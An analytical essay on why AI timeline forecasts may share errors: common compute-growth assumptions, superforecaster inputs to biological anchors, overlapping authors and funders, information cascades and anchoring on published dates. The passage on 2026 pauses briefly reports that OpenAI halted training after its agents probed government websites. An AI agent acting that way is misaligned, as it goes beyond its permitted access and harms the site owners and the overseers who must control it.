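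Astral Codex Ten also uses METR's graph. The post argues that AI is already smart enough for most knowledge work but lacks qualities such as agency and awareness of its situation. It also argues that time horizons are growing fast enough to reach human level around the early end of its forecast range. The post says its author mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, so METR's data affect its forecast both directly and through that project's forecast. If METR's tasks make AI look better at long projects than it is, both forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

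METR's trend may not be independent of compute either. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much compute OpenAI used for research and training from 2018 to 2025 and compared it with the time horizons of its models. Both grew exponentially, at nearly the same rate. This is a reason to doubt Sarma and colleagues, who list compute growth, benchmark scores and time horizons as independent trend lines that can corroborate one another.

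They explain this with a model in which compute affects the time horizon twice. Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used for training, and A a multiplier for better algorithms. Then

Y = F(A × C)

for some function F, which means that the horizon depends on effective compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments also use compute. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

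dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much more experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With steadily growing E, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments each keep the same share of total compute, the result is

growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where e is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95. On these assumptions, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. When they also include the growing number of researchers, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead.

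The match between the two lines doesn't by itself show that one caused the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional, whatever caused them to grow. OpenAI's staff, for example, also grew roughly exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used much the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since they had only two families, estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and saw some sign of diminishing returns.

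The comparison supports the claim that more training compute gives longer horizons, but it can't show that compute produces better algorithms, because the models in each family used the same algorithms. By the paper's estimates, about half of compute's effect on the horizon comes through better algorithms, so if algorithms kept improving at their old pace while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter.

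### If compute growth halves after 2028

There are good reasons to expect growth in compute to slow somewhat around 2028. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about that year and more slowly afterwards. Astral Codex Ten predicts a worldwide shortage of compute at about the same time. Whitfill and colleagues also cite Epoch AI researchers who argue that growth will slow because bigger projects take longer to prepare.

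Investment hadn't slowed by 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025. But four more years of growth at that rate would take their spending to about $7 trillion in 2030. Davidson put world output at around $100 trillion a year in 2023, so spending growth would have to slow fairly soon even if investors remained enthusiastic.

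The effect of a slowdown depends mostly on how much of the wait is left when it starts. If the growth rate halves, the remaining wait doubles. If that happens in 2029, a milestone due in 2028 isn't affected, one due in 2031 arrives about two years late, and one due in 2050 arrives more than twenty years late.

The table applies this rule to a scenario in which compute growth halves at the start of 2029. One column assumes that algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion, as in Whitfill and colleagues' main model. The other assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

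| Forecast | No slowdown | Algorithms slow too | Algorithms keep their pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year horizon at 80%, doubling every 4 months | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 | Late 2029 |
| One-year horizon at 80%, doubling every 7 months | Mid-2031 | Late 2033 | Spring 2032 |
| Biological anchors, median | 2052 | About 2075 | 2062 to 2065 |

(The first two rows start from ten-hour tasks at the beginning of 2027, as in the earlier example. The dates for biological anchors are rough and could be too early, because Cotra's spending already grows more slowly after 2040 and eventually levels off at 1% of GDP.)

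Applying the same rule to Davidson's takeoff model would move its median from 2043 to about 2057. The delay would be shorter if software kept improving at its old pace. The overall estimate from his semi-informative priors would hardly change, falling from 8% to about 7%. The version that counts calendar years would stay at 4%. The version that counts compute would have about a quarter fewer trials by 2036, so its estimate would fall from 15% to about 12%.

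The AI Futures Project's November forecasts would barely change either, because a slowdown that starts in 2029 comes too late to affect dates in 2027 and 2028. The slowdown would matter a great deal if those dates turned out to be too early.

One can only guess how much a slowdown would change the forecasts from surveys and platforms. If forecasters had assumed steady growth and then applied the doubling rule, Metaculus's median would move from 2033 to 2037 and the AI Impacts median from 2042 to 2055. The real changes would probably be smaller, because some forecasters already expect a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten, for example, lists the compute shortage as one reason AGI might arrive late. Surveys might also take years to change, since most respondents would notice the slowdown only when new systems stopped improving as quickly.

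For nearby milestones, the published estimates of delay are larger than the table suggests. Whitfill and colleagues find that with OpenAI's projected compute, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. A four-year delay to the 50% milestone would require compute growth to fall by considerably more than half. Their forecasts start from the older seven-month doubling time. If the faster trend that Kokotajlo and Lifland now use holds, agents could pass the one-month milestone before any slowdown began. But when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

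All of this assumes that AI can't speed up its own development without more compute, a possibility known as a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues exclude it by construction. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models what could happen if AI does speed up research. Its equation for the pace of progress is

pace = research productivity × (research compute)^ε.

Productivity rises tenfold between the Automated Coder and TED-AI. The exponent ε is 1/2, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and AI goes from Automated Coder to TED-AI in about 18 months, 15 of which are spent on the first half of the distance. If compute growth is halved from the start with everything else unchanged, the equation gives between 22 and 23 months. The delay of four to five months is only about a quarter of the original time, because by then much of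 the acceleration comes from the AI itself.

Whether compute limits algorithmic progress therefore matters a lot, and well-informed forecasters disagree about it. Astral Codex Ten prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's partly because Kokotajlo's depend on a several-step argument, which the post's author admits to not fully following, that a compute shortage won't slow algorithmic progress.

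Slower growth in computing power would make almost every forecast too early and none too late, so the forecasts share a source of error. But the delays range from almost nothing to more than twenty years and are generally longest for the forecasts with the latest dates, so dates that are close together now could end up far apart.

### What happened when superforecasters supplied the inputs

Results from a forecasting tournament can be used to check how much of the biological anchors date comes from the growth assumptions alone. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of its questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar put the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question into the model and left Cotra's training requirements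 unchanged.

| | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Computation per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the compute needed every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that enough compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
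| The same by 2100 | 78% | 60% |
| Median date for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Changing only these inputs moved the median by about forty years. A companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), gives a median of about 2080. The growth of spending made the biggest difference. Excluding algorithmic progress, the compute in the largest training run doubles about every 15 months under Cotra's inputs, compared with about every 33 months under the superforecasters' inputs.

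Some of the disagreement is smaller than the table suggests. The XPT asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. The XPT's question about algorithms concerned image recognition, where progress is probably easier than it is for AGI. The XPT also didn't ask about training requirements, which Hadshar describes in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* as a very important driver of the results. If the requirement is low enough, TAI could arrive soon even with the slow growth that the superforecasters predicted.

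Hadshar also compares the output of Cotra's model with the superforecasters' own forecasts. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070. When asked directly after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. That question defined TAI strictly, as AI that raises world output by more than 15% in a year, but their median for AGI by 2070 was still only 13%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters probably wouldn't accept the model's assumptions. If so, their late dates come partly from expecting slow compute growth and partly from doubting that enough compute would produce TAI, or from thinking TAI would need much more of it.

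On other questions the same group came close to the model. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance by 2100, compared with the model's 20% and 60%. Their median date for "advanced AI" that could pass four specified tests was 2060. Their answers weren't consistent enough to settle which comparison is fairer. About 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

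The check supports treating the biological anchors forecast as a bet on continued compute growth, because changing the growth assumptions moves that forecast by decades. It counts against treating every forecast this way, because a person's forecast of compute growth can have little to do with their forecast of transformative AI.

### When the shared assumption is a good one

Agreement among the methods is still defensible if the assumption they share is true. Sarma and colleagues argue that compute trends are a real signal, because they follow from hardware economics and investment, and that scaling laws have held with some regularity. They report that training compute for leading models has grown four to six times a year since 2010.

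Forecasts of slower growth have also done badly so far. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimates already showed a higher cost when Hadshar wrote in 2023. The superforecasters and Cotra both underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy, but Cotra was closer.

On this defence, the agreement is sound but conditional. The forecasts together support a statement like "if compute keeps growing at something near its recent rate, AGI is likely within a few decades", but readers have to estimate for themselves how likely that growth is. Suppose someone thinks TAI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2045 if the growth continues and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If they give continued growth a 70% chance, their overall forecast is 48%. New evidence about power supplies, chip factories or investors should change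 the 70%.

The defence works better for the growth of compute than for the claim that enough compute will lead to AGI. Davidson's takeoff model assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current machine-learning approaches, without a new paradigm. Sarma and colleagues describe a broad group of researchers who think current methods need significant additions or replacements. One of them, Yann LeCun, argues that language models cannot plan and have no internal model of how the world works. Those in the group who think targeted improvements will be enough tend to expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, while the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. Compute could keep growing fourfold every year for another decade and researchers still wouldn't know which side was right, unless AGI arrived in that time.

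### No deliberate slowdown

Many forecasts also depend on nobody choosing to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project states this as a condition of its forecasts for 2027. The equations of biological anchors, the takeoff model and time-horizon extrapolation have no term for a ban or a treaty, so their dates depend on the same condition. Respondents to surveys and forecasting platforms, however, can allow for a pause if they think one is likely, and some presumably do.

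Events in 2026 made this condition harder to take for granted. In August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Pauses this short hardly affect a forecast for 2028, let alone the 2030s, but they matter more as evidence that a leading company will sometimes stop training.

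A longer pause might also delay AI by less than its length. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute keeps growing whether or not anyone uses it for research. Suppose all progress stops for 12 months at the Automated Coder stage while companies continue to install chips. When research resumes, there is four times as much compute, and progress is twice as fast as it would have been a year earlier. By the model's equations, TED-AI then arrives about 23 months after the Automated Coder instead of 18, so the pause delays it by only about five months. If the pause also stopped the growth of compute, it would delay TED-AI by the full 12 months.

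## Overlap among the people who make the forecasts

Forecasters who use different methods can still make the same mistake if they read, advise and fund one another. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) warned that this was probably already happening among people who worry about advanced AI. He suspected that many more people stated a timeline than had worked one out, and he seldom heard them say where their dates came from. Listeners might then treat each date as a separate opinion, when all of them could come from about ten people.

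Clarke's main worry was overconfidence. Suppose a listener and ten acquaintances all start from even odds on TAI by 2050, and each acquaintance now gives it a 60% chance, which was Cotra's figure. A listener who treats the ten estimates as independent will end up at 98%, but should end up at 60% if all ten acquaintances took the number from Cotra.

People may defer without noticing. As one commenter on Clarke's post pointed out, someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away "because of" several technical facts may think the facts persuaded them, when they mostly trusted the speaker. The speaker also chose which facts to mention.

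### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke followed the post with a survey, which Kokotajlo had suggested. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often discuss AI risk, named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. They most often named Cotra and themselves, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, came next. All other answers, including Metaculus, were much less common. Weighting first, second and third choices at three, two and one points changed the order somewhat but not the overall pattern.

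Five people therefore stood out, which fits Clarke's guess of about ten. They may represent fewer than five separate views. The survey's analysts grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with the biological anchors model because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments.

The large number of people who named themselves seems to count against Clarke's view, but some of them may have overstated their independence. One user later admitted that they had perhaps been too eager to claim a view of their own, having mostly picked up their beliefs from people around them. Those who gave less popular names could also have been deferring indirectly to Cotra or Kokotajlo, if the people they named relied on either of them.

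The respondents were volunteers from two websites, and they gave names without saying how much each person had influenced them. Their answers are decent evidence that a few people had a lot of influence in one community, but almost no evidence about the thousands of conference authors who answered the AI Impacts surveys.

### Who made the forecasts in Epoch AI's review

People at Open Philanthropy produced four of the ten timelines in Epoch AI's 2023 review: biological anchors, the semi-informative priors, Cotra's personal forecast and Karnofsky's. Cotra also built the biological anchors model, and Karnofsky drew on both models for his forecast. When Epoch AI's staff rated how much they trusted each forecast, the two Open Philanthropy models got 78% of the weight among models, and the two personal forecasts got 29% of the weight among judgment-based forecasts.

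Epoch AI gave Samotsvety's forecast a weight of 40%, the largest among the judgment-based forecasts, but that forecast was less independent than it looks. Samotsvety (2023) updated its dates because "our colleagues at Epoch" had asked for new ones. It adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, and some of its forecasters still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors. One contributor, Misha Yagudin, also commented on the Epoch AI review that includes the forecast. This is no sign of favouritism, since reviewers often consult the people whose work they describe and Epoch AI's own staff set the weights.

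Without Cotra's and Karnofsky's forecasts, the judges' medians run from 2039 to 2059, almost the same range as before, and the middle date is still 2043. So the judges' rough agreement doesn't depend on Open Philanthropy's staff. The agreement between models and judges does, because biological anchors, which came from Open Philanthropy, is the only model whose median falls within the judges' range. Working for the same organisation didn't force people to the same answer, though, since Davidson's priors also came from Open Philanthropy and their median is after 2100.

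Weak links between all the forecasters could matter more than strong links between a few, so finding the obvious duplicates may not be enough. As an invented example, suppose the errors of the two Open Philanthropy judges have a correlation of 0.8, those of Samotsvety and Metaculus have a correlation of 0.6, and the other eight pairs are uncorrelated. The average of the five judgments is then worth about 3.2 independent forecasts. If those eight pairs instead have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone follows the same news, the average is worth only about 2.0.

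### Who paid for them

Open Philanthropy also funded several of the organisations whose forecasts people compare with those of its staff. It lists six grants to AI Impacts and five to Metaculus. Epoch AI received $1.96 million in June 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Epoch — General Support (2022)*), seven months before Sevilla (2023) announced the review in *Literature review of TAI timelines*.

| Organisation | Forecasting work | Earliest support in the records | Total of the grants in the records |
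|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Surveys of conference authors | 2016 | $1.5 million |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 2019 | $11.9 million |
| Epoch AI | Review of timelines, research on trends | 2022 | $13.2 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | XPT and LEAP | 2022 | $17.7 million |

(The totals are sums of individual grants and may miss some. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's total comes from the $6.3 million recorded in Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* and the $10.1 million in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*. Good Ventures is a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy.)

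At least six of the ten forecasts in Epoch AI's review came from Open Philanthropy's staff or from organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded by the time of the review. The review itself also came from such an organisation. Of the five judgments, only Samotsvety's has no such link in these records.

Later grants paid for particular forecasts. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists a $345,000 grant from August 2023, which presumably funded that year's survey. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $1.07 million to set up a panel of AI experts, very probably LEAP.

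A shared funder is much weaker evidence of a shared error than a shared author is. AI Impacts used grants to send out surveys, but the dates came from thousands of researchers, most of whom had probably never dealt with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid for results that contradicted its own staff. It awarded the Forecasting Research Institute a $75,000 prize for its report on the XPT, a forecasting tournament whose superforecasters gave much later dates than Cotra.

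Funding probably has more influence on which forecasts exist. Open Philanthropy made most of its grants to AI Impacts and Epoch AI as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. A funder that thought AGI was a century away would have had little reason to fund so much research into when it would arrive, so people with early timelines may have had more time and money to develop them. Open Philanthropy also wanted to use the results in its own decisions. Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, a note on the $5.5 million grant of May 2022, says the improved platform was expected to help Open Philanthropy and its grantees plan their work.

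Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

### The same people in newer forecasts

Eli Lifland has contributed to forecasts that look separate. Samotsvety thanked him and nine others for discussing its 2023 forecast or submitting predictions for it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he says that he wrote the first draft of the AI 2027 scenario in early 2024, worked on it full time with Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, and later concentrated on the timelines and takeoff forecasts. His medians now appear in the AI Futures Project's updates. A reader who cites Samotsvety from 2023 and the AI Futures Project from 2026 as two sources is therefore partly counting Lifland twice.

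Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts of AI 2027, including the final one, to make it more engaging. His June 2026 forecast, with a median of 2034, mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, so it is better read as his adjustment to that group's views than as a check on them.

Readers can also attribute a forecast to the wrong person. Lifland told AXRP that the project's website at first displayed results based on his estimates, labeled as such, but journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. The website now displays results based on Kokotajlo's estimates.

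### How honest forecasters come to share errors

Selection into the field could produce both agreement and bias even if every forecaster were honest and nobody copied anyone. Suppose AI researchers' medians are normally distributed around 2060 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and only those with a median before 2045 find the subject urgent enough to work on. About 16% would join the field, and their medians would average 2037 with a standard deviation of less than seven years. An outsider would see sincere specialists who had reached similar dates separately. If the true date were 2060, all their medians would be more than 15 years too early.

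One comment on Clarke's post gives an example from philosophy. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments better, but people who already believe in God are probably also more likely to choose the subject. Samotsvety acknowledged a similar risk in its forecast, since members who found AI important may have been keener to take part.

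Shared reading has a similar effect. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on the danger of power-seeking AI, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland recalls getting started by reviewing other people's work, including that report and Davidson's takeoff model. Careful reviewing helps find a report's mistakes, but reviewers also tend to accept its way of dividing up the problem. Readers may well overlook anything important that the report omits.

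A group can also pick up an error by borrowing another group's definition. Samotsvety borrowed the idea of an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to unmask the AI. The group pointed out that judges might still spot an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable. It told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition, which should have reduced the problem. A group that took the wording literally would give a later date for reasons that have little to do with how useful AI is.

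Drafts often go to the same few readers. Kokotajlo and Hadshar, for instance, both gave feedback on Clarke's post about people relying too much on one another. Such readers catch many mistakes, but an error they all miss can remain in every paper they check.

Members of a community can also ignore the same critics. Another of Clarke's commenters, Geoffrey Miller, argued that people in AI safety may dismiss critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus out of group loyalty and pay too little attention to fields such as cognitive science and the history of technology. If those fields contain good reasons to expect later dates, forecasters inside the community would all miss them.

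### Insiders and outsiders on the same question

If belonging to this community leads people to forecast earlier dates, outsiders should give later dates for the same event. Most comparisons can't test this because the groups were asked about different events. For example, the conference authors gave dates for HLMI, but none of the inside groups did. Two sets of forecasts come closer to a fair test.

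| Event | Year of forecast | Group | 50% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that meets Metaculus's four conditions | 2022 | Metaculus forecasters | 2039 |
| The same | 2022 | XPT experts | 2046 |
| The same | 2022 | XPT superforecasters | 2060 |
| LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 2047 |
| The same | 2026 | LEAP experts | 2050 |

The order of the 2022 forecasts is what we would expect from Clarke's argument. The superforecasters, who were selected for their general forecasting record, gave the latest date. According to Hadshar, 23 or 24 experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters answered the XPT question. Both groups were very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 2029 to 2097 for the experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters. The 14-year gap between their medians is therefore only rough evidence.

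Expertise alone doesn't explain the order. Nine of the XPT experts specialised in the subject, and their median was also 2046. Metaculus lets anyone forecast, yet its date was seven years earlier than theirs. This fits the suspicion that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, although the two projects also combined their forecasts differently.

By 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters had closed, and superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates on LEAP's question. This suggests that knowing a lot about AI doesn't by itself lead someone to forecast an early date, though it doesn't prove that superforecasters had caught up, because the definition and the panel had both changed. The AI Futures Project forecast a nearly identical milestone for around 2028, about twenty years earlier than either LEAP group did. The biggest difference in 2026 was therefore between one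 small group of insiders and everyone else, including other experts.

The outside groups weren't completely independent of the insiders, either. AI Impacts reports that its first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so some later respondents had probably seen its results. The comparison also doesn't show which side is right. Insiders may predict earlier dates because of how they entered the field, or because they have followed the evidence more closely. The XPT superforecasters, after all, greatly underestimated what companies would spend on training AI.

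### What overlap leaves unexplained

Insiders disagree too much for simple copying to fully explain the agreement between their forecasts, and they would probably disagree less if they only wanted to fit in. The medians of Samotsvety's eight forecasters ranged from 2034 to 2060, even though most of the forecasters had read and discussed the same report. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2030 and Lifland's was about 2035, although they worked in the same small organisation and used the same model. Both had recently moved their medians later and would soon move them earlier again.

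Forecasters who disagree about dates can still agree about what counts as evidence. In a 2023 dialogue, Cotra, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about how soon AI could automate AI research. Erdil thought that lasting weaknesses might well prevent full automation, while Cotra thought developers could probably get around one such weakness by training AI directly on research engineering. But all three said they would move to substantially earlier dates if AI got much better at transfer learning, or using what it learned in one task to master another quickly. If better transfer learning turned out to be a poor sign of progress towards AGI, all three would make the same mistake, even though their dates differed.

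Experts normally know one another. Anyone who wants to spend a year studying AI timelines needs an employer or a funder, and few organisations pay for such work. Readers who threw out every forecast with a personal or financial link to another would lose most of the careful ones and keep many from people who had hardly thought about the question. But in most fields experiments can expose an error that all the specialists share, while few such tests exist for long-range AI forecasts.

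Deferring to someone better informed can be sensible. Evan Gaensbauer, another commenter on Clarke's post, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it, and the belief turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. The people who trusted him probably did better than they would have by guessing, but they were all repeating the same forecast.

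Clarke asked people to name the person they defer to and explain how they defer, not to stop deferring. Some forecasters go further and publish probabilities close to what they would believe if they ignored other people's views. This is hard to do well, because someone who has spent years talking about timelines can't easily tell which of their beliefs came from those conversations. Naming a source is easier, and if ten people say they took their date from Cotra, a listener knows to examine Cotra's reasons once.

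## Whether forecasters anchor on published reports

A published date can influence people who think they have reached their own view, and they can't name a source they don't know they have. Psychologists call this influence anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

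The date in an AI report isn't random, so a reader who moves their forecast towards it may have a good reason, such as learning from the report's arguments or trusting its author. Anchoring on the date would be a mistake, but in all three cases the reader's forecast comes to depend on the report's, so the two no longer count as separate forecasts.

### How people respond to each other's estimates

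Copying can be sensible for each person and still mislead the group. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this effect in 1992 and called it an information cascade. Suppose people decide one after another whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Each has a private clue that is right two times in three, and each sees the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. If the first two people answer "yes", the third should answer "yes" even with a clue that points to "no", because two clues outweigh one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third answer and should also answer "yes", as should everyone after that. If people follow their own clue whenever the evidence is balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, however many people join. A majority vote of 100 people who answered separately would be wrong less than 0.1% of the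 time.

Forecasters who give dates are less likely to get stuck like this. A yes-or-no answer can reveal nothing about a forecaster's own evidence, but a forecaster who moves from 2045 to 2041 after reading a report that gives 2035 still reveals some of theirs.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects numerical estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the authorities registered there in 2006. Students answered every question five times, alone in a cubicle, and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and no answers from others for the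 remaining two.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the differences between students' estimates, but it didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the slight fall in the combined error to the questions they chose. Most guesses were too low, but a few enormous ones pulled the average far too high. For the murder question, the average first guess was 838 and the true answer was 198. Students who moved towards the average therefore usually raised their guesses, which happened to bring them closer to the truth.

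Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, got a more encouraging result when they let people explain their estimates. Students in groups of eight to ten made an estimate, discussed it online for 90 seconds, and then estimated again. The second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of 16 questions and closer together on most. Students who worked alone didn't improve.

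These results are compatible because Lorenz and colleagues were mainly interested in the group's error, while Gürçay and colleagues compared individuals' errors. For any set of estimates, the average of the individuals' squared errors equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals' average squared error must fall too. Reading other people's forecasts could therefore make individual forecasts more accurate on average without improving the average of all the dates.

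Which effect matters more probably depends on the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how centralised the influence is and how the initial estimates are distributed. A few people seem to have much of the influence over views on AI timelines, at least among people who worry about AI risk, so results from groups whose members have equal influence may not apply.

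### What copying does to a set of dates

Gürçay and colleagues modelled a person's second estimate as a weighted average:

second estimate = (c/n) × first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median,

where n is the size of the group and c is how many members the person expects to do worse. In a group of ten, someone who expects four others to do worse gives their own estimate a weight of 0.4 and the group's a weight of 0.6.

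The same arithmetic applies to a published report. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2050, but a widely read report gives 2035. Several forecasters have private evidence that points to dates from 2045 to 2055, with an average of 2050. If each gives the report a weight of 0.6 and their own evidence 0.4, their forecasts run from 2039 to 2043. The forecasters now agree to within four years instead of ten, but the true date is well outside their range. Their average forecast is 2041, nine years too early, because it includes 60% of the report's 15-year error.

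Anchoring on a published report can make each forecaster more accurate but their average less accurate. Suppose the report and five forecasters' private estimates are each typically off by 15 years, with independent errors. If each forecaster gives the report 60% of the weight and their private estimate 40%, their individual forecasts will typically be off by 10.8 years instead of 15. But the average of the five will typically be off by 9.4 years, compared with 6.7 if they had ignored the report.

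A reader who knew how much weight a forecaster gave to a published estimate could calculate the date suggested by the forecaster's own evidence. For example, if a forecaster gave 60% weight to a published estimate of 2035 and forecast 2039, their own evidence would suggest (2039 − 0.6 × 2035) / 0.4 = 2045. Forecasters rarely state their weights and may not know them.

Under this model, a forecaster who gives a report a weight of 0.6 should move their own forecast by about 14 months when the report's date changes by two years, if nothing else changes. A forecaster who is only averaging can't move past the report's date.

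### Published dates beside the Metaculus medians

Metaculus is a good place to test for anchoring because its forecasters can revise their dates at any time. When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community's median "for a while" so that the first forecasts don't bias later ones. Under a March 2020 rule, the median stayed hidden until ten people had forecast. After that, forecasters see it unless they choose to hide it. The question about weakly general AI opened in January 2020, so forecasters have been able to see its median for years.

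Forecasters may therefore be most likely to anchor on their own community's median, which would make it slow to change. Suppose new evidence justifies a date five years earlier, but everyone gives the displayed median a weight of 0.6. The median moves two years earlier in the first round of updates, and the total shift reaches 3.2 years after the second round and 3.9 after the third. Such anchoring would show up as a series of moves in the same direction after a single piece of news.

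Saved copies of the medians give a rough history. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), the median date for weakly general AI shifted earlier by about 25 years between early 2020 and July 2023. The Metaculus question page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), showed medians for both weakly general and general AI in February 2025. Its median for weakly general AI was almost the same that October. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, kept copies of the general AI question from early 2026, and a Metaculus question list dates from that July.

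The table lists these medians alongside the main reports and some of the model releases. Kokotajlo's dates come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

| When | Report or release | Weakly general AI, median | General AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Biological anchors (about 2050); GPT-3 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| August 2022 | Cotra's update (2040) | | |
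| October 2022 | | | 2039 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | | |
| July 2023 | | January 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 (Kokotajlo's median: 2028); o3 | | |
| October 2025 | | October 2027 | |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo moves to about 2030; Gemini 3 | | |
| Early February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex; Claude Opus 4.6 | | |
| 26 February 2026 | | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | | September 2032 |
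| April 2026 | AI Futures Project moves AGI about 1.5 years earlier | | |
| July 2026 | | September 2027 or August 2028 | November 2030 or October 2032 |

(The two dates in each cell of the last row come from copies that disagree.)

After 2020, the median forecast for general AI moved from about 2070 to 2039. Averaging with biological anchors can't explain this, because the model's date was about 2050 and an average would have fallen between 2050 and 2070. By October 2022 the median was a year from the 2040 date in Cotra's update, as we would expect if forecasters had anchored on it. But this is weak evidence of anchoring, because the median could already have been near 2040 before she published the update.

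AI 2027 was a poor test of anchoring on the weakly general AI question, because the median was already October 2027 and someone who anchored on 2027 would have had no reason to move. The general AI question is a better test. If its forecasters had given a weight of 0.6 to Kokotajlo's median of 2028, their median should have moved from mid-2032 to early 2030. Instead, it was April 2033 by late February 2026. This counts against a large new effect from AI 2027, though forecasters may have taken Kokotajlo's early dates into account long before. He had held a median of 2027 since late 2022 and had often said so in public.

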